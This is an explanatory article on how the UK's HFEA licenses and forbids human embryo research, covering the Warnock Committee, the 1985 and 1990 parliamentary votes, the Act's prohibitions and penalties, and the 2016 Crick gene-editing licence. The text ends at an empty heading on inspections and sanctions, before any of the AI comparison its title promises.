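# Licensing embryo research in the United Kingdom: how the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority permits and forbids, and what it suggests for AI developers

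## Why did Britain choose to license embryo research and not ban it?

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) regulates fertility treatment and human embryo research in the United Kingdom. Parliament created it through the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 (the 1990 Act), and it has operated since August 1991. Anyone who wants to create, keep or use human embryos for research must first get the HFEA's permission for that particular project, and the 1990 Act forbids some kinds of work altogether. For some twenty years before the 1990 Act, British scientists had studied human embryos with no law on the subject. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted by more than three to one for a bill that would have banned this research, but five years later it voted by nearly two to one to allow it.

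### Embryos, Acts and licences

In natural conception, the gametes (egg and sperm) meet inside the woman's body. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a doctor removes eggs from the woman's ovaries, laboratory staff mix them with sperm in a dish, and the doctor places one or more of the resulting embryos in her uterus. Fertility drugs usually ripen several eggs at once, so a clinic may end up with more embryos than it can transfer. Researchers can study these spare embryos if the couple agree. They can also create embryos for research by fertilising donated eggs, but some people who accept research on spare embryos object to this.

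Fertilisation takes up to 30 hours, after which the single cell begins to divide. An embryo in the body implants in the wall of the uterus between roughly the fifth and the eleventh day. At about 14 days, when the embryo measures around a millimetre, the primitive streak appears, the first visible line of the future body axis. Until then, nobody can tell which cells will become the fetus and which will become supporting tissue such as the placenta. The embryo can split into twins only until the streak forms. A high proportion of embryos die naturally before this stage.

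An Act is a law that both Houses of Parliament, the elected Commons and the unelected Lords, have debated and passed. Regulations are laws that a minister writes under a power in an existing Act, and they need a vote in Parliament but no new Act. A research licence, by contrast, is the Authority's permission for a named project to create, keep or use human embryos at named premises. A researcher who does such work without a licence commits a crime.

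### The Warnock Committee

Louise Brown, the world's first IVF baby, was born in July 1978 at Oldham General Hospital in the north of England, after years of work by Robert Edwards, Patrick Steptoe and Jean Purdy with little official help. The Medical Research Council (MRC), a public funder of medical science, turned down Edwards and Steptoe's request for support in 1971, according to Theodosiou and Johnson's *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (2011; PGD is the testing of IVF embryos for inherited disease before transfer). Many doctors thought it unethical to transfer an IVF embryo until someone could show that the children would be healthy.

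Ministers then took four years to act. In a 2017 lecture published by the HFEA, Frank Dobson, who spoke for Labour on health in the 1980s and later became Health Secretary, blamed the delay on politicians' dislike of pronouncing on morals and said that "no-one knew what to do for the best". In July 1982 the government appointed a committee of inquiry under the philosopher Mary Warnock. Its sixteen members included doctors, scientists, lawyers and theologians. Cavaliere (2017), in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*, counts about 300 experts and organisations that gave evidence, and 695 letters and submissions from the public.

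Some people who wrote to the committee held that a human life begins at fertilisation and deserves protection from that moment, some for religious reasons and others because the embryo could become a person. Their opponents answered that a potential person is not an actual one, and would have let research continue for as long as scientists could keep embryos alive. The committee set aside the question of when a person begins and asked how the law ought to treat the embryo. It concluded that the embryo has a special status and deserves some legal protection, though less than a person. Thompson, in *The Embryo and the Regulator*, a speech he gave as the Authority's chief executive 40 years after the report, traces that status to the embryo's potential and notes that the 1990 Act never uses the phrase "special status". On this view, an embryo deserves more protection than other tissue but does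 not have a child's rights, so some research is permissible and the remaining dispute is over its limits.

The committee considered the fifth day, when implantation begins, and the eleventh, when it ends. Anne McLaren, its developmental biologist, proposed the primitive streak instead. She later said that if she had to name the stage at which she began being herself, it would be this one. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) dates the choice to a meeting on 9 November 1983.

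Biology explains where the committee drew the line, but not why it expressed the line as a number. Warnock thought that Parliament would never have accepted a limit that only described a stage of development. "Everybody can count up to 14, and everybody can keep a record," she said at the age of 94, in an interview excerpted in BioEdge's *Warnock reminisces about her famous report on embryo experimentation*. She was looking back more than thirty years, but her practical point is easy to check. An inspector can compare two dates in a laboratory's records without having to judge what an embryo looks like.

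The 14-day limit also barely restricted scientists at the time. As Cavaliere points out, nobody could then keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for much more than a week, and serious pressure on the limit came only after 2016, when two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days.

Critics on both sides called the 14-day limit arbitrary, since there is no great moral difference between a 13-day embryo and a 15-day one. Supporters of research concluded that it should continue for as long as was technically possible, while opponents concluded that it should never start. The philosopher John Harris objected to the weight the committee gave to public feeling, because not every feeling is a moral one. Cavaliere replies that such critics mistake the committee's job, which was to find rules that people with incompatible views could live under. This seems right as an account of politics, but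 it offers little to someone who believes that the embryo is a person and would therefore hardly accept its destruction on day 13 as a compromise.

Three members of the committee took roughly that view and refused to endorse any embryo research. The members were further divided over making embryos specifically for research. A doctor could not responsibly place an embryo in a woman after an experiment that might have damaged it, so the research always ended in the embryo's destruction, which Warnock said "people described as murder". Even so, the members agreed unanimously on 63 recommendations, as Lord Ennals told the House of Lords (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 1984). The committee's report, published in July 1984, proposed creating a statutory body to license both fertility treatment and embryo research, and making it a crime to keep an embryo beyond 14 days. Its foreword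 explained in general terms that "there must be some barriers that are not to be crossed."

### Powell's bill and the voluntary licensers

Most of the peers and MPs who spoke on the report that autumn opposed embryo research outright. One peer called it murder "in a moral sense". Scientists were alarmed. By November 1984, an MRC advisory group was already drafting a plan to license research voluntarily together with the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists. Theodosiou and Johnson quote an internal MRC memo from that month, whose writer had heard that Norman Fowler, the cabinet minister responsible for health, feared pressure for a moratorium and was about to ask for self-regulation himself.

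In 1985 the two organisations set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority, later renamed the Interim Licensing Authority, with Dame Mary Donaldson as chair. It examined applications from IVF clinics and research groups and held them to ethical guidelines, but it had no legal power to stop or punish anyone.

In December 1984 Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced the much stricter Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. It would have banned the creation or use of a human embryo for any purpose except to help an infertile woman become pregnant. Petitions came in on both sides. One from Kettering, with more than a thousand names, described the newly fertilised embryo as "a real, living individual human being"; its text is in Hansard (1985) for 15 February, the day of the main vote. Patients of the Bourn Hall IVF clinic, who feared that the bill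 would slow improvements in their treatment, sent two petitions against it with 51 signatures in total. Hansard (1985) for 7 June reproduces these in part.

The Commons backed Powell by 238 votes to 66, with supporters from four parties. A week later, The Spectator's *Notes* (1985) said he had probably destroyed any chance of a law along the lines Warnock had proposed.

Powell's bill never became law, though MPs did not vote it down. It was a private member's bill, meaning one introduced by an ordinary MP rather than the government. Such bills get little debating time, and opponents can kill them by talking until it runs out. Dobson recalled committee sittings that lasted all night, and then a marathon speech by the Labour MP Dennis Skinner that finished the bill off on the floor of the House. A motion on 7 June to give it unlimited time (Hansard 1985) did not save it. Ken Hargreaves, who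 tried to revive the ban the following year, complained in a speech reported in Hansard that "the will of Parliament is thwarted by the minority". He had a point, since the only vote MPs had so far taken had favoured a ban.

### How the majority changed

The delay gave researchers time to campaign. Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, who worked on embryos at Cambridge with MRC money, had begun writing to MPs and newspapers in late 1984. In November 1985 the campaigners founded a pressure group, Progress, which drew support from disability charities such as Mencap. They came to base their case more on inherited disease than on infertility. A Progress briefing sent to every MP in January 1988 had five lines on IVF treatment and 28 on "preventing handicap".

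A poll from April 1985 suggests why Britain chose to license embryo research. Support was 32 per cent, but it rose to 51 per cent when interviewers asked people to suppose that the research would help to eliminate genetic diseases. Assuming success makes the research look more appealing, but campaigners could put the same question to MPs.

Powell had weakened his own side by approving of embryo testing, which he said his bill would allow, even though he abhorred destructive research. Some anti-abortion campaigners deserted him because doctors would discard the embryos that failed the test. Scientists replied that nobody could develop the test without the research he wanted to ban. When he challenged them to name real projects, they went to work on some. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the political fight itself brought embryo testing into being. The dates fit, since serious work on the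 human technique began only in 1986, but Johnson is not a neutral source because he helped to start the campaign.

In April 1990, five days before the key Commons vote, Robert Winston's team at Hammersmith Hospital in London announced the first pregnancies after such a test. Winston believed that the announcement had decisively changed opinion in Parliament. It cannot be the whole explanation, because the Lords had already voted for research by almost three to one before the bill left them in March.

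Turnout was also much higher in 1990, when 557 MPs voted, than in 1985, when Powell's bill came up on a Friday and only 304 did. A general election took place between the two votes, and the anti-research side shrank from 238 to 193 while the pro-research side grew from 66 to 364. Campaigners probably converted some opponents, but they seem to have won more support from MPs who had stayed away in 1985 or had not yet entered the House.

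### The vote of 1990

After a consultation in 1986 and a policy paper in 1987, the government introduced its own bill in the Lords in November 1989. It declared itself neutral on embryo research. Clause 11 contained two alternatives, one allowing the new Authority to license research and one forbidding it, and members of each party could vote as they liked. Lord Mackay, the Lord Chancellor, thought that no bill had taken this form before (Hansard, 1989). The Lords voted to allow research and rejected a compromise amendment from Lord Jakobovits that would have confined it to spare embryos.

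In the Commons debate of 23 April 1990, recorded in Hansard, opponents of research argued that scientists owe an embryo what they owe any human subject. One MP said that nobody should do anything to an embryo "except for its own good". Opponents argued that the natural deaths of many embryos did not justify research, since infant mortality was high through most of history and nobody thought that it excused experiments on babies. They also doubted the benefits, arguing that scientists had found the cystic fibrosis gene without embryo research and that surgeons had learned to transplant kidneys by trying to save each patient. Embryo testing would not cure anybody, they said, because it only identified which embryos to discard. Several speakers also warned that the 14-day limit would be extended, and the Authority has since lent some support to that fear by recommending 28 days.

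Supporters argued on moral grounds that no individual exists before the primitive streak, and that a spare embryo has no future in any case. They added that IVF then succeeded only 10 to 20 per cent of the time and that more than one pregnancy in five miscarried. They also said that animals could not stand in for people, and Jo Richardson, who spoke for Labour, cited a genetic test that worked on mouse embryos and failed completely on human ones. David Steel, the former Liberal leader, pointed out that a ban would deny parents a test in the embryo's first days but leave them free to abort an affected fetus months later. This was a strong argument, but only for MPs who accepted abortion.

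Some opponents of embryo research would have allowed it if the embryo was then implanted in a womb. Kenneth Clarke, the Health Secretary, answered that doctors would not implant an embryo they believed to be defective, and that researchers thought it wrong to make the mother part of the experiment.

Clarke, who openly favoured research, accepted the opponents' logic. He said that for anyone who believed the embryo was a human being from fertilisation, that "must be the end of the matter". He did not think debate could bring the two sides together. But both sides felt there was something special about the embryo, and nearly everyone wanted a law of some kind. Clarke told MPs that without one, a scientist could lawfully try to clone a person or make a human-animal hybrid. That night the House rejected the ban by 364 votes to 193.

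### Why not leave it to ministers?

Clarke had argued for an independent body three weeks earlier, in the debate of 2 April (Hansard, 1990). Ian Paisley, the Northern Irish unionist leader, wanted the minister to take these decisions and answer to MPs for them. Clarke replied that this would put ministers and the House in "a permanently difficult position", under constant political pressure to take sides on medical and scientific questions. Looking back, Dobson was glad that MPs and ministers had never had to rule on individual cases, and that the public had not had to watch them do it.

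Parliament also did not want to leave the matter to scientists. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair of the Authority could be a doctor, an embryologist or someone who had taken part in embryo research. Lay people had to make up more than half, but no more than two thirds, of the other members. *The embryo as moral work object*, a study of staff in IVF clinics, describes the Authority's creation as crucial to the Act's passage because it made research answerable to the public.

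The voluntary body helped by showing that licensing could work. Clarke knew of no complaint against it in five years, and his junior minister, Virginia Bottomley, knew of no research that had gone ahead without its approval. This is limited evidence, because a body without legal powers would struggle to find research that someone wanted to hide. The new Authority would have the criminal law behind it. Ministers kept the right to appoint its members and had to lay its code of practice before Parliament. The Act itself set the outer limits, including the 14-day limit, so the Authority could not change them.

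## What does the law forbid outright, and what can be licensed?

Since October 2009, when most of the 2008 amendments took effect, the 1990 Act has divided work on human embryos into three categories. The first is absolute prohibitions, which no licence can authorise. The second is licensable activities, which are crimes without a licence from the Authority. The third is work outside the Act, which needs no permission from the Authority.

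### Absolute prohibitions

The best-known prohibition is the 14-day limit. Under section 3(3)(a), no licence can authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. Section 3(4) treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, "beginning with the day on which the process of creating the embryo ...". The first day counts, so an embryo fertilised on 1 March reaches the limit at the end of 14 March, even if the streak has not yet appeared. If the streak appears sooner, the researcher must stop then.

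Time in the freezer does not count towards the 14-day limit. A laboratory can freeze an embryo at the end of its fifth day, thaw it ten years later and still have nine days left. Freezing a 16-day embryo does not make it lawful to keep, because section 2 treats storage as a form of keeping.

Second, section 3(2) forbids placing any embryo in a woman except a permitted embryo. Section 3ZA defines this as an embryo created when a sperm from a man's testes fertilises an egg from a woman's ovaries. The nuclear and mitochondrial DNA of the egg, the sperm and every cell of the embryo must be unaltered, and every cell must come from the division of the embryo's own cells. This excludes cloned embryos, since cloning puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg without fertilisation. It also excludes embryos made from eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, embryos with edited genes, and embryos with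 cells added from elsewhere.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, as it stood in August 1991, only forbade anyone to place a live non-human embryo in a woman. Parliament replaced that wording in 2008 with a description of what doctors may transfer. An embryo that does not fit the description is now illegal to transfer, however it was made, so the ban also covers techniques that nobody has yet thought of. Section 3ZA(5) allows one exception, under which regulations may treat an egg or embryo as permitted after a process "designed to prevent the transmission of serious mitochondrial disease". Ministers used this power in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015*.

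Section 3(3)(b) forbids placing a human embryo in any animal, so a scientist cannot use an animal's womb to overcome the limits of growing embryos in a dish. Section 3A, which Parliament added through a criminal justice Act in 1994, forbids fertility treatment with eggs taken from an embryo or fetus.

Human-animal embryos have their own rules in section 4A, which calls them human admixed embryos. They include an animal egg given a human nucleus in place of its own, an embryo made from human sperm and an animal egg, and a human embryo with added animal DNA or cells. Researchers may make them under licence, but may not place them in a woman or an animal, or keep them beyond 14 days or the appearance of the streak, whichever comes first. The definition leaves out an animal embryo with a few human cells, because most of its DNA is animal.

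### Licensable activities

Section 3 contains the licence requirement, and Schedule 2 sets out what each kind of licence can cover. A research licence covers one project at one site, names one supervisor and lasts at most three years, while a treatment licence can last five. A clinic cannot do research under its treatment licence, so its scientists need a separate licence to do research on spare embryos. A research licence can also authorise creating embryos for the project, a practice Lord Jakobovits tried to ban in 1990.

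Paragraph 3A of the schedule contains a closed list of purposes. The Authority can license an activity only if it seems "necessary or desirable" for one of these:

- increasing knowledge about serious disease or other serious medical conditions
- developing treatments for them
- increasing knowledge about the causes of less serious congenital conditions
- advancing the treatment of infertility
- increasing knowledge about the causes of miscarriage
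- developing better contraception
- developing ways to detect genetic abnormalities in embryos before implantation
- increasing knowledge about how embryos develop

The Authority may also license work that could yield knowledge useful for the first two purposes, which allows basic research before any treatment is foreseen.

The original list of research purposes was shorter and centred on reproduction and inherited disease. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Research Purposes) Regulations 2001* added the purposes of increasing knowledge about embryo development and serious disease, and using that knowledge to develop treatments. This allowed the Authority to license research on embryonic stem cells, which can grow into any tissue of the body. The 2008 Act then added similar purposes to the schedule.

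The list of permitted research purposes no longer excludes much, because almost any experiment on a human embryo will teach researchers something about how embryos develop. It still excludes uses that are not research into health or reproduction, such as routine safety tests on consumer products.

Paragraph 3(5) is harder to meet. The Authority must be satisfied that any use of embryos is "necessary for the purposes of the research"; "desirable" is not enough. If mouse embryos or cultured human cells could answer the question, the Authority must refuse the licence. But the test covers only whether the project needs embryos, not whether it is important enough to justify destroying them. A researcher who sets out to learn how human embryos differ from mouse embryos can therefore meet it almost by definition. Much depends on how the Authority's committees and expert reviewers examine an application.

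The people whose eggs and sperm made the embryo can veto its use. Under Schedule 3, their consent must be written and signed, and must name the purposes for which the embryo may be used, such as research. They may also attach conditions. Before signing, they must be offered counselling, given proper information and told how they can withdraw consent.

Paragraph 6 of the schedule requires consent from each person whose eggs, sperm or other cells went into the embryo. If a couple conceived with donor sperm, for example, they cannot give their spare embryos to research unless the sperm donor also agreed to that use. Anyone whose consent is required can withdraw it by written notice until the laboratory has used the embryo in a project.

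Under paragraph 2, donors consent to "any project of research", so the law does not require them to approve each study. This is convenient for laboratories, which may receive an embryo years after the couple signed. But people who would accept work on miscarriage and object to gene editing need to write that down as a condition.

### Work outside the Act

Section 1 defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", including an egg that is being fertilised or undergoing any other process that could produce an embryo. The Act governs only embryos outside the body, so it does not apply to naturally conceived embryos in the womb.

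Because the definition requires a live embryo, a team that kills and preserves one on its thirteenth day can study thin slices of it for years without breaching the 14-day limit. Taking stem cells from an embryo counts as using the embryo, so it needs a research licence. The cells that then multiply in a dish are not an embryo, and the Act's embryo rules do not cover experiments on them. For the same reason, the rules do not cover gene editing in a patient's blood cells or, on the usual reading, stem cell-based embryo models, which scientists grow from human stem cells to imitate part or all of an early embryo.

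Nobody needs the Authority's permission for work that the Act does not cover, and the Authority has no power under the Act to stop it. Other laws and university ethics committees may still restrict it.

### The penalties

Section 41 sets two main maximum sentences. Breaking an absolute prohibition carries up to ten years in prison, a fine or both. These prohibitions cover keeping an embryo past the 14-day limit, placing one in an animal, and placing anything but a permitted embryo in a woman. The maximum is two years for creating, keeping or using a human embryo without a licence, and for obtaining a licence with information the applicant knows to be false, or without caring whether it is true. Prosecutors can take these lesser offences to a magistrates' court, where the maximum is six months. A licensed person who gives or receives unauthorised payment for eggs, sperm or embryos also faces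 up to six months.

Making a human-animal embryo without a licence is an exception to this pattern. It carries ten years in prison even though the Authority can license the work, while making an ordinary human embryo without a licence carries two. The special status of the human embryo cannot easily explain the difference, since an embryo made wholly from human cells has at least as good a claim to that status.

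A technician who creates or uses an embryo without a licence has a defence if she was following someone else's directions and reasonably believed that a licence covered them both. This defence does not apply to the absolute prohibitions. But people working under a licence have a defence to any offence under the Act if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to avoid committing it.

### Who can move the limits

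Only a new Act can lengthen the 14-day limit, because section 3 gives ministers no power to do so by regulations. Public views can inform such a change, and participants in the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Public dialogue*, part of a review of the 14-day rule, considered different ways to govern embryo research. Parliament has relaxed an absolute prohibition before, when the 2008 Act repealed the original Act's ban on replacing the nucleus of a cell in an embryo.

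Regulations are quicker. Under section 45, the Secretary of State, the cabinet minister responsible, must lay a draft before Parliament, and each House must approve it before the most important powers in the Act can take effect. Members can accept or reject the draft but cannot amend it. The powers include:

- adding research purposes to the closed list (Schedule 2, paragraph 3A)
- forbidding further uses of embryos (section 3(3)(c))
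- widening the definition of an embryo (section 1(6))
- changing the definition of human-animal embryos (section 4A(11))
- allowing treatments for mitochondrial disease (section 3ZA(5))

Parliament also limited these powers. For example, ministers cannot use section 1(6) to classify anything with animal DNA as an embryo. They can change the rules on testing IVF embryos before transfer, but cannot use that power to let parents choose a child's sex for reasons other than health.

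Ministers therefore have more scope to tighten the research rules without a bill than to loosen them. They can forbid a new use of embryos or bring a new entity under the Act. They can also add a research purpose or permit a treatment for mitochondrial disease, but they cannot relax the limits in section 3 on how long researchers may keep an embryo or where they may put it.

The government extended this arrangement in 2008. A paper on that year's bill, in the House of Lords' *Select Committee on Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform First Report*, cites the 2001 regulations as proof that such powers can keep the law up to date. It defends the powers as a way to allow "rapid responses within a broad framework agreed by Parliament". The bill contained 29 delegated powers, 18 of them to make regulations. Ministers have used such powers sparingly, at least in recent years. A list on the UK Parliament's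 website, *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 Work packageable things*, shows only two sets of regulations under the Act since 2017, and neither concerned research. One extended storage periods during the pandemic, and the other changed standards for eggs, sperm and embryos in treatment.

The Authority can act without a vote in Parliament, but only within these limits. It grants and refuses licences, attaches conditions to them, and writes the guidance that licence holders follow. It revised the eighth edition of its *Code of Practice* (2009) nine times between April 2010 and July 2016, while Parliament has overhauled the Act only once. The Code can change what a laboratory must do from one year to the next, but it cannot make a forbidden act lawful, and section 41 does not make breaching the Code a crime.

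### Five imagined projects

| Project | Layer | Who would have to act to allow it | Maximum prison term for going ahead today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a gene in donated embryos and grow them for 7 days | Licensable activity | The Authority, by granting a research licence | 2 years without a licence |
| Grow a donated embryo for 16 days | Absolute prohibition | Parliament, by a new Act | 10 years |
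| Transfer an edited embryo to a woman's womb | Absolute prohibition | Parliament, by a new Act | 10 years |
| Test a cosmetic ingredient on embryos for 5 days | Licensable activity, but for an unlisted purpose | Parliament, by regulations, and then the Authority | 2 years |
| Grow an embryo-like structure from stem cells | Outside the Act | Nobody | None |

The gene-editing project could be licensed as research. Schedule 2 forbids altering an embryo's DNA under a treatment licence, with an exception for mitochondrial disease, but its paragraphs on research licences contain no such ban. To get a licence, the team would have to show that its question fits the list, that answering it requires human embryos, and that the donors consented.

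Parliament would have to change at least two provisions before a doctor could transfer one of those embryos: the definition of a permitted embryo in section 3ZA and the ban on altering DNA in Schedule 2. The legislation needed would depend on the type of disease, not on the strength of the safety evidence. Correcting the cystic fibrosis gene before a transfer would take a new Act. Regulations might be enough for a process that corrects faulty mitochondrial DNA, because the power in section 3ZA(5), as worded, covers any process designed to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, not only donation.

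The cosmetics test shows that the layers are less distinct than the table suggests. Using embryos is a licensable activity, but no licence can cover this use until regulations add a purpose that allows it, so for now the company can't go ahead, and neither can the team with the 16-day embryo. The company might instead present the study as research into whether the ingredient causes miscarriage, which is a permitted purpose. The Authority would then have to decide whether that was the real aim, and whether tests on animals or cells would be enough.

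The last project needs no permission unless the structure resembles an embryo so closely that a court would call it a live human embryo. Regulations under section 1(6) could bring it under the Act even if the resemblance were weaker. The team would then need a research licence, and the absolute prohibitions would apply to the structure as they do to any embryo, unless the regulations provided otherwise.

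## How is a research licence granted, checked and enforced?

Parliament wrote the tests for a research licence, but the Authority's members and staff apply them. How strict the system is therefore depends a good deal on who these people are and what they can do to a team that breaks the rules.

### Who decides, and who pays

Ministers appoint the Authority's members, normally for three years at a time. Under the original rules, which still apply, the chair and deputy chair must be lay people, and doctors, embryologists and others involved in embryo research must fill at least a third of the other seats but fewer than half. The HFEA's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) lists five professionals and eight lay people besides the chair. One of the eight is the deputy chair, so professionals hold five of the twelve seats that the quota covers, and a sixth professional among those twelve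 would break the rule.

The minimum share of doctors and scientists guarantees that some members understand the science. The maximum means that, if everyone attends, they cannot win a vote of the full Authority without lay support.

Under its *Standing orders* (2026), the HFEA delegates its licensing powers, so the full Authority does not rule on each application. A Licence Committee of seven Authority members meets six times a year to decide on new research licences and the more complex renewals. Panels of three staff handle routine matters, including some research renewals, and a single officer approves small changes such as a new address.

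The Department of Health and Social Care oversees the Authority under a framework agreement that it published in July (DHSC, 2026). The Secretary of State sets objectives, determines the budget and answers for the Authority in Parliament. Officials from both bodies meet every quarter, and the department approves the annual business plan. The agreement gives ministers no role in deciding individual licences, as Kenneth Clarke wanted in 1990. Ministers could still put pressure on the Authority through its budget and appointments.

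The Authority's operating income was £6.8 million in 2025–26. About 85 per cent of its funding came from fees and bank interest, and the rest from a government grant. Clinics pay a fee for every cycle of IVF, listed as £85 in the February 2022 table of charges (HFEA, 2022). A research team pays only when it applies. The fee is £500 for most projects and £750 for those that derive stem cells from embryos or use cloning techniques.

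At those prices, the 25 research licences in force at the end of 2025 would bring in roughly £4,000 to £6,000 a year if each came up for renewal every three years. That is less than 0.1% of the Authority's income, so fertility patients and taxpayers pay for nearly all the supervision of embryo research. The Authority once proposed raising the research fee from £200 to £6,000 because the government expected regulated bodies to cover the full cost of regulation. The Scientist's *UK stem cell research at risk* reported that researchers protested this would stifle new fields. Today's fee is far below £6,000.

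The question could come up again, because the Authority is reviewing its fees and wants them to cover its full costs. The present arrangement also makes research oversight depend on income from fertility treatment. When clinics carried out fewer treatments than expected in 2025–26, the Authority went into deficit and delayed recruitment.

### From application to licence

A team must first choose the licence's named supervisor, known as the person responsible, who must make sure that staff are suitable, use proper practices and comply with the licence conditions. In *HFEA License Applications*, which sets out the procedure for researchers at Imperial College London, Gardner (2024) advises them to discuss the project with the Authority before they apply.

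The team then submits an online form and pays the fee. The HFEA's *General Directions 0008* (2024) require supporting documents, including a floor plan of the premises, the information and consent forms for donors, and a completed self-assessment. The person responsible must also have completed the Authority's entry programme. If anything is missing, the Authority will not normally consider the application.

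Staff then send the application to outside scientists for peer review. The reviewers consider whether the project falls within the Act, whether it needs human embryos, and whether it needs the number and type requested.

A research ethics committee, usually one run by the National Health Service (NHS), examines the project separately. According to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Human Embryo Experiments*, the Authority's guidance requires the committee's approval, though the Act does not. But none of the three projects the Authority licensed in 2012 had ethics approval at the time.

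Inspectors must visit the premises before the Authority can grant a licence. They normally read many of the documents beforehand and spend half a day to a day on site. Their report goes to the Licence Committee, which can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with extra conditions. The applicant and the person responsible must accept the conditions in writing before the Authority issues the licence.

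Every research licence also carries standard conditions. Under the version revised in July 2022 (HFEA, 2022), the laboratory may not use embryos obtained for one project for any other purpose. Trained staff must explain the research to donors in plain terms, and someone not directly involved in a patient's treatment must be available to discuss the research with her. Patients can therefore put questions to someone other than the doctors they depend on to have a baby.

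The team sends the Authority a progress report each year and a final report when the project ends. To continue after the licence expires, the team must apply for renewal and meet the same tests again.

An applicant who disagrees with the committee has 28 days to appeal. Seven independent people, none of them members of the Authority, hear the first stage, and a different independent group of seven hears the second. Appeals against a suspension go straight to the second group.

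### The Crick Institute's application to edit embryos

In 2015 Kathy Niakan, a biologist at the Francis Crick Institute in London, applied to renew a licence for research on stem cells from donated embryos and to add gene editing to the project, which had been licensed since 2005. The minutes of the HFEA's *Licence Committee* (2016), published with the inspectors' report, record her request and how the committee reached its decision.

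Niakan wanted to find out which genes a human embryo needs in its first days. Her team had compared gene activity in human and mouse embryos and found large differences, so results from mice could mislead. The new work would use CRISPR-Cas9, in which a short strand of RNA guides a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often makes an error that disables the gene. The team would practise on stem cells, then disable the gene OCT4 in embryos and see how they developed. If that worked, the team would go on to genes that are active in human embryos but not in mouse embryos.

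Two inspectors visited the laboratory on 20 October 2015. They found that staff labelled every embryo, kept proper records and checked them regularly to make sure no embryo passed 14 days. One incubator, in a room shared with other groups, had no lock. Niakan promised not to use it until it had one, and the inspectors made no formal recommendation. They did record one "major" failing, because the ethics approval did not cover the new work.

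The peer reviewers had more serious doubts. Both questioned whether the team could get enough embryos at the earliest stages, when editing works best. Clinics usually let embryos grow for two or three days before choosing one to transfer, so few spare embryos are still single cells. The first reviewer could not support the project based on the original application. The second asked whether the design used as few embryos as possible, and suggested turning genes down with RNA instead of cutting the DNA. Niakan answered both reviewers in detail.

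Four members of the committee met on 14 January 2016, with Andy Greenfield, a geneticist, as chair and Lee Rayfield, a bishop, as deputy chair. The committee accepted that the work needed human embryos, because some of the gene products under study are absent from mouse embryos at the same stage and stem cells cannot reproduce everything an embryo does. They also judged that CRISPR-Cas9 was more likely to succeed than the reviewer's alternative.

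The committee decided that the shortage of embryos bore on whether the research was feasible but should not affect the licence. This reading of its task is debatable, because a project that runs out of suitable embryos may use up those it has and learn little, which matters if the embryo has a special status. The committee's better answer was that Niakan had planned the work in steps, each with an estimated number of embryos, and would move to the next only if the results justified it.

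The committee set no limit on the number of embryos. It found the numbers she proposed justified, but the minutes do not give them. According to the inspectors' report, the laboratory received 736 embryos over the three years of the previous licence and thawed 367, of which 118 were good enough for research. The same report lists 149 embryos as used in 2014 alone, which is hard to reconcile with these figures unless that count includes embryos that the team thawed and then found unusable.

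The committee renewed the licence for three years but barred the team from starting any of the new work until an ethics committee had approved it and the Authority had seen the evidence. It also asked to see the project's annual data itself, and required any later application to come back to the Licence Committee instead of the staff panel. The licence did not allow the team to create embryos.

The condition about ethics was needed because the ethics committee had at first told Niakan to get her licence before asking for its approval, while the Authority expected to see that approval with the application. By the time the Licence Committee met, the ethics committee had agreed to consider her case. The confusion put no embryo at risk, since the team could not start without both approvals, but it could delay an applicant by months.

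The decision made Niakan's team the first in Britain with permission to edit human embryos. In *HFEA grants permission to genetically edit human embryos*, BioNews expected the team to be the first outside China to do so.

Lord Alton, who had long opposed embryo research, asked ministers to publish the information that the Crick would give to donors. He also asked why Niakan had requested the deletion of the word "surplus" from the project's title. According to UKPOL's *Lord Alton of Liverpool* (2016), the minister replied that Niakan had given no reason and did not have to. The minister added that the change did not alter how patients would donate embryos. The minister also said that the Authority publishes its inspection reports and minutes but not the other papers in an application. An outsider can therefore follow the committee's reasoning but cannot check everything it relied on. The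 Crick said it would put the donor information on its website.

Niakan's team published its first results in *Nature* in 2017. Human embryos without a working OCT4 gene had trouble forming a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that an embryo becomes at about five days, whereas mouse embryos without the gene do form one and fail later. For this gene at least, the committee was right to accept that the team could not answer its question by studying mice.

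### How many licences, and how long they take

Only 23 centres held research licences at the end of 2025, according to a summary the HFEA (2026) prepared for its March meeting. They held 25 licences between them, and six of the centres also treat patients. The figures below compare research licences with those for treatment and storage.

| | Research | Treatment and storage |
|---|---|---|
| Licences in force, end of 2025 | 25 | 117 |
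| Applications for a first licence, 2024 | 1 | 5 |
| Applications for a first licence, 2025 | 1 | 3 |
| Renewal inspections considered, 2024 | 11 | 22 |
| Renewal inspections considered, 2025 | 4 | 35 |
| Licences given up voluntarily, 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| Licences given up voluntarily, 2025 | 1 | 4 |
| Licences running for the maximum term, end of 2025 | 25 | 101 |

The drop in research renewals from 11 to 4 may mean little, since licences last three years and the number expiring varies from year to year. New projects are a better guide to the field's health, and only one team applied to start one in each year. The field may have been busier in 2012, judging by the three licences of that year, if that figure covers only new projects.

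The summary does not give the number of research licences refused, but it records that nobody made representations or appealed against any licensing decision in 2025. If the Authority turned down an application, the applicant did not contest it. The Authority can also withhold approval without refusing. In January 2026, for example, the Licence Committee adjourned a request from the Human Embryo Research Centre to change its licensed activities and asked for more information. Teams may also drop or rewrite a weak proposal after an early talk with staff or a critical peer review, which would keep refusals rare even if the tests were strict.

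The Authority aims to process most applications within four months, according to Gardner. In 2025–26 it told centres its decision an average of 60 working days after inspection, compared with 54 the year before and a target of 80. These averages cover all licences, most of them for clinics, and exclude the time before inspection, when peer review takes place. The committee considering the Crick's application met twelve weeks after the inspection. A team in Newcastle got the country's first licence to make stem cells by cloning in August 2004, three months after it announced its application, according to Pincock's *UK grants cloning license*. The novelty of the research does not seem to have slowed either decision much.

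### Inspections and sanctions

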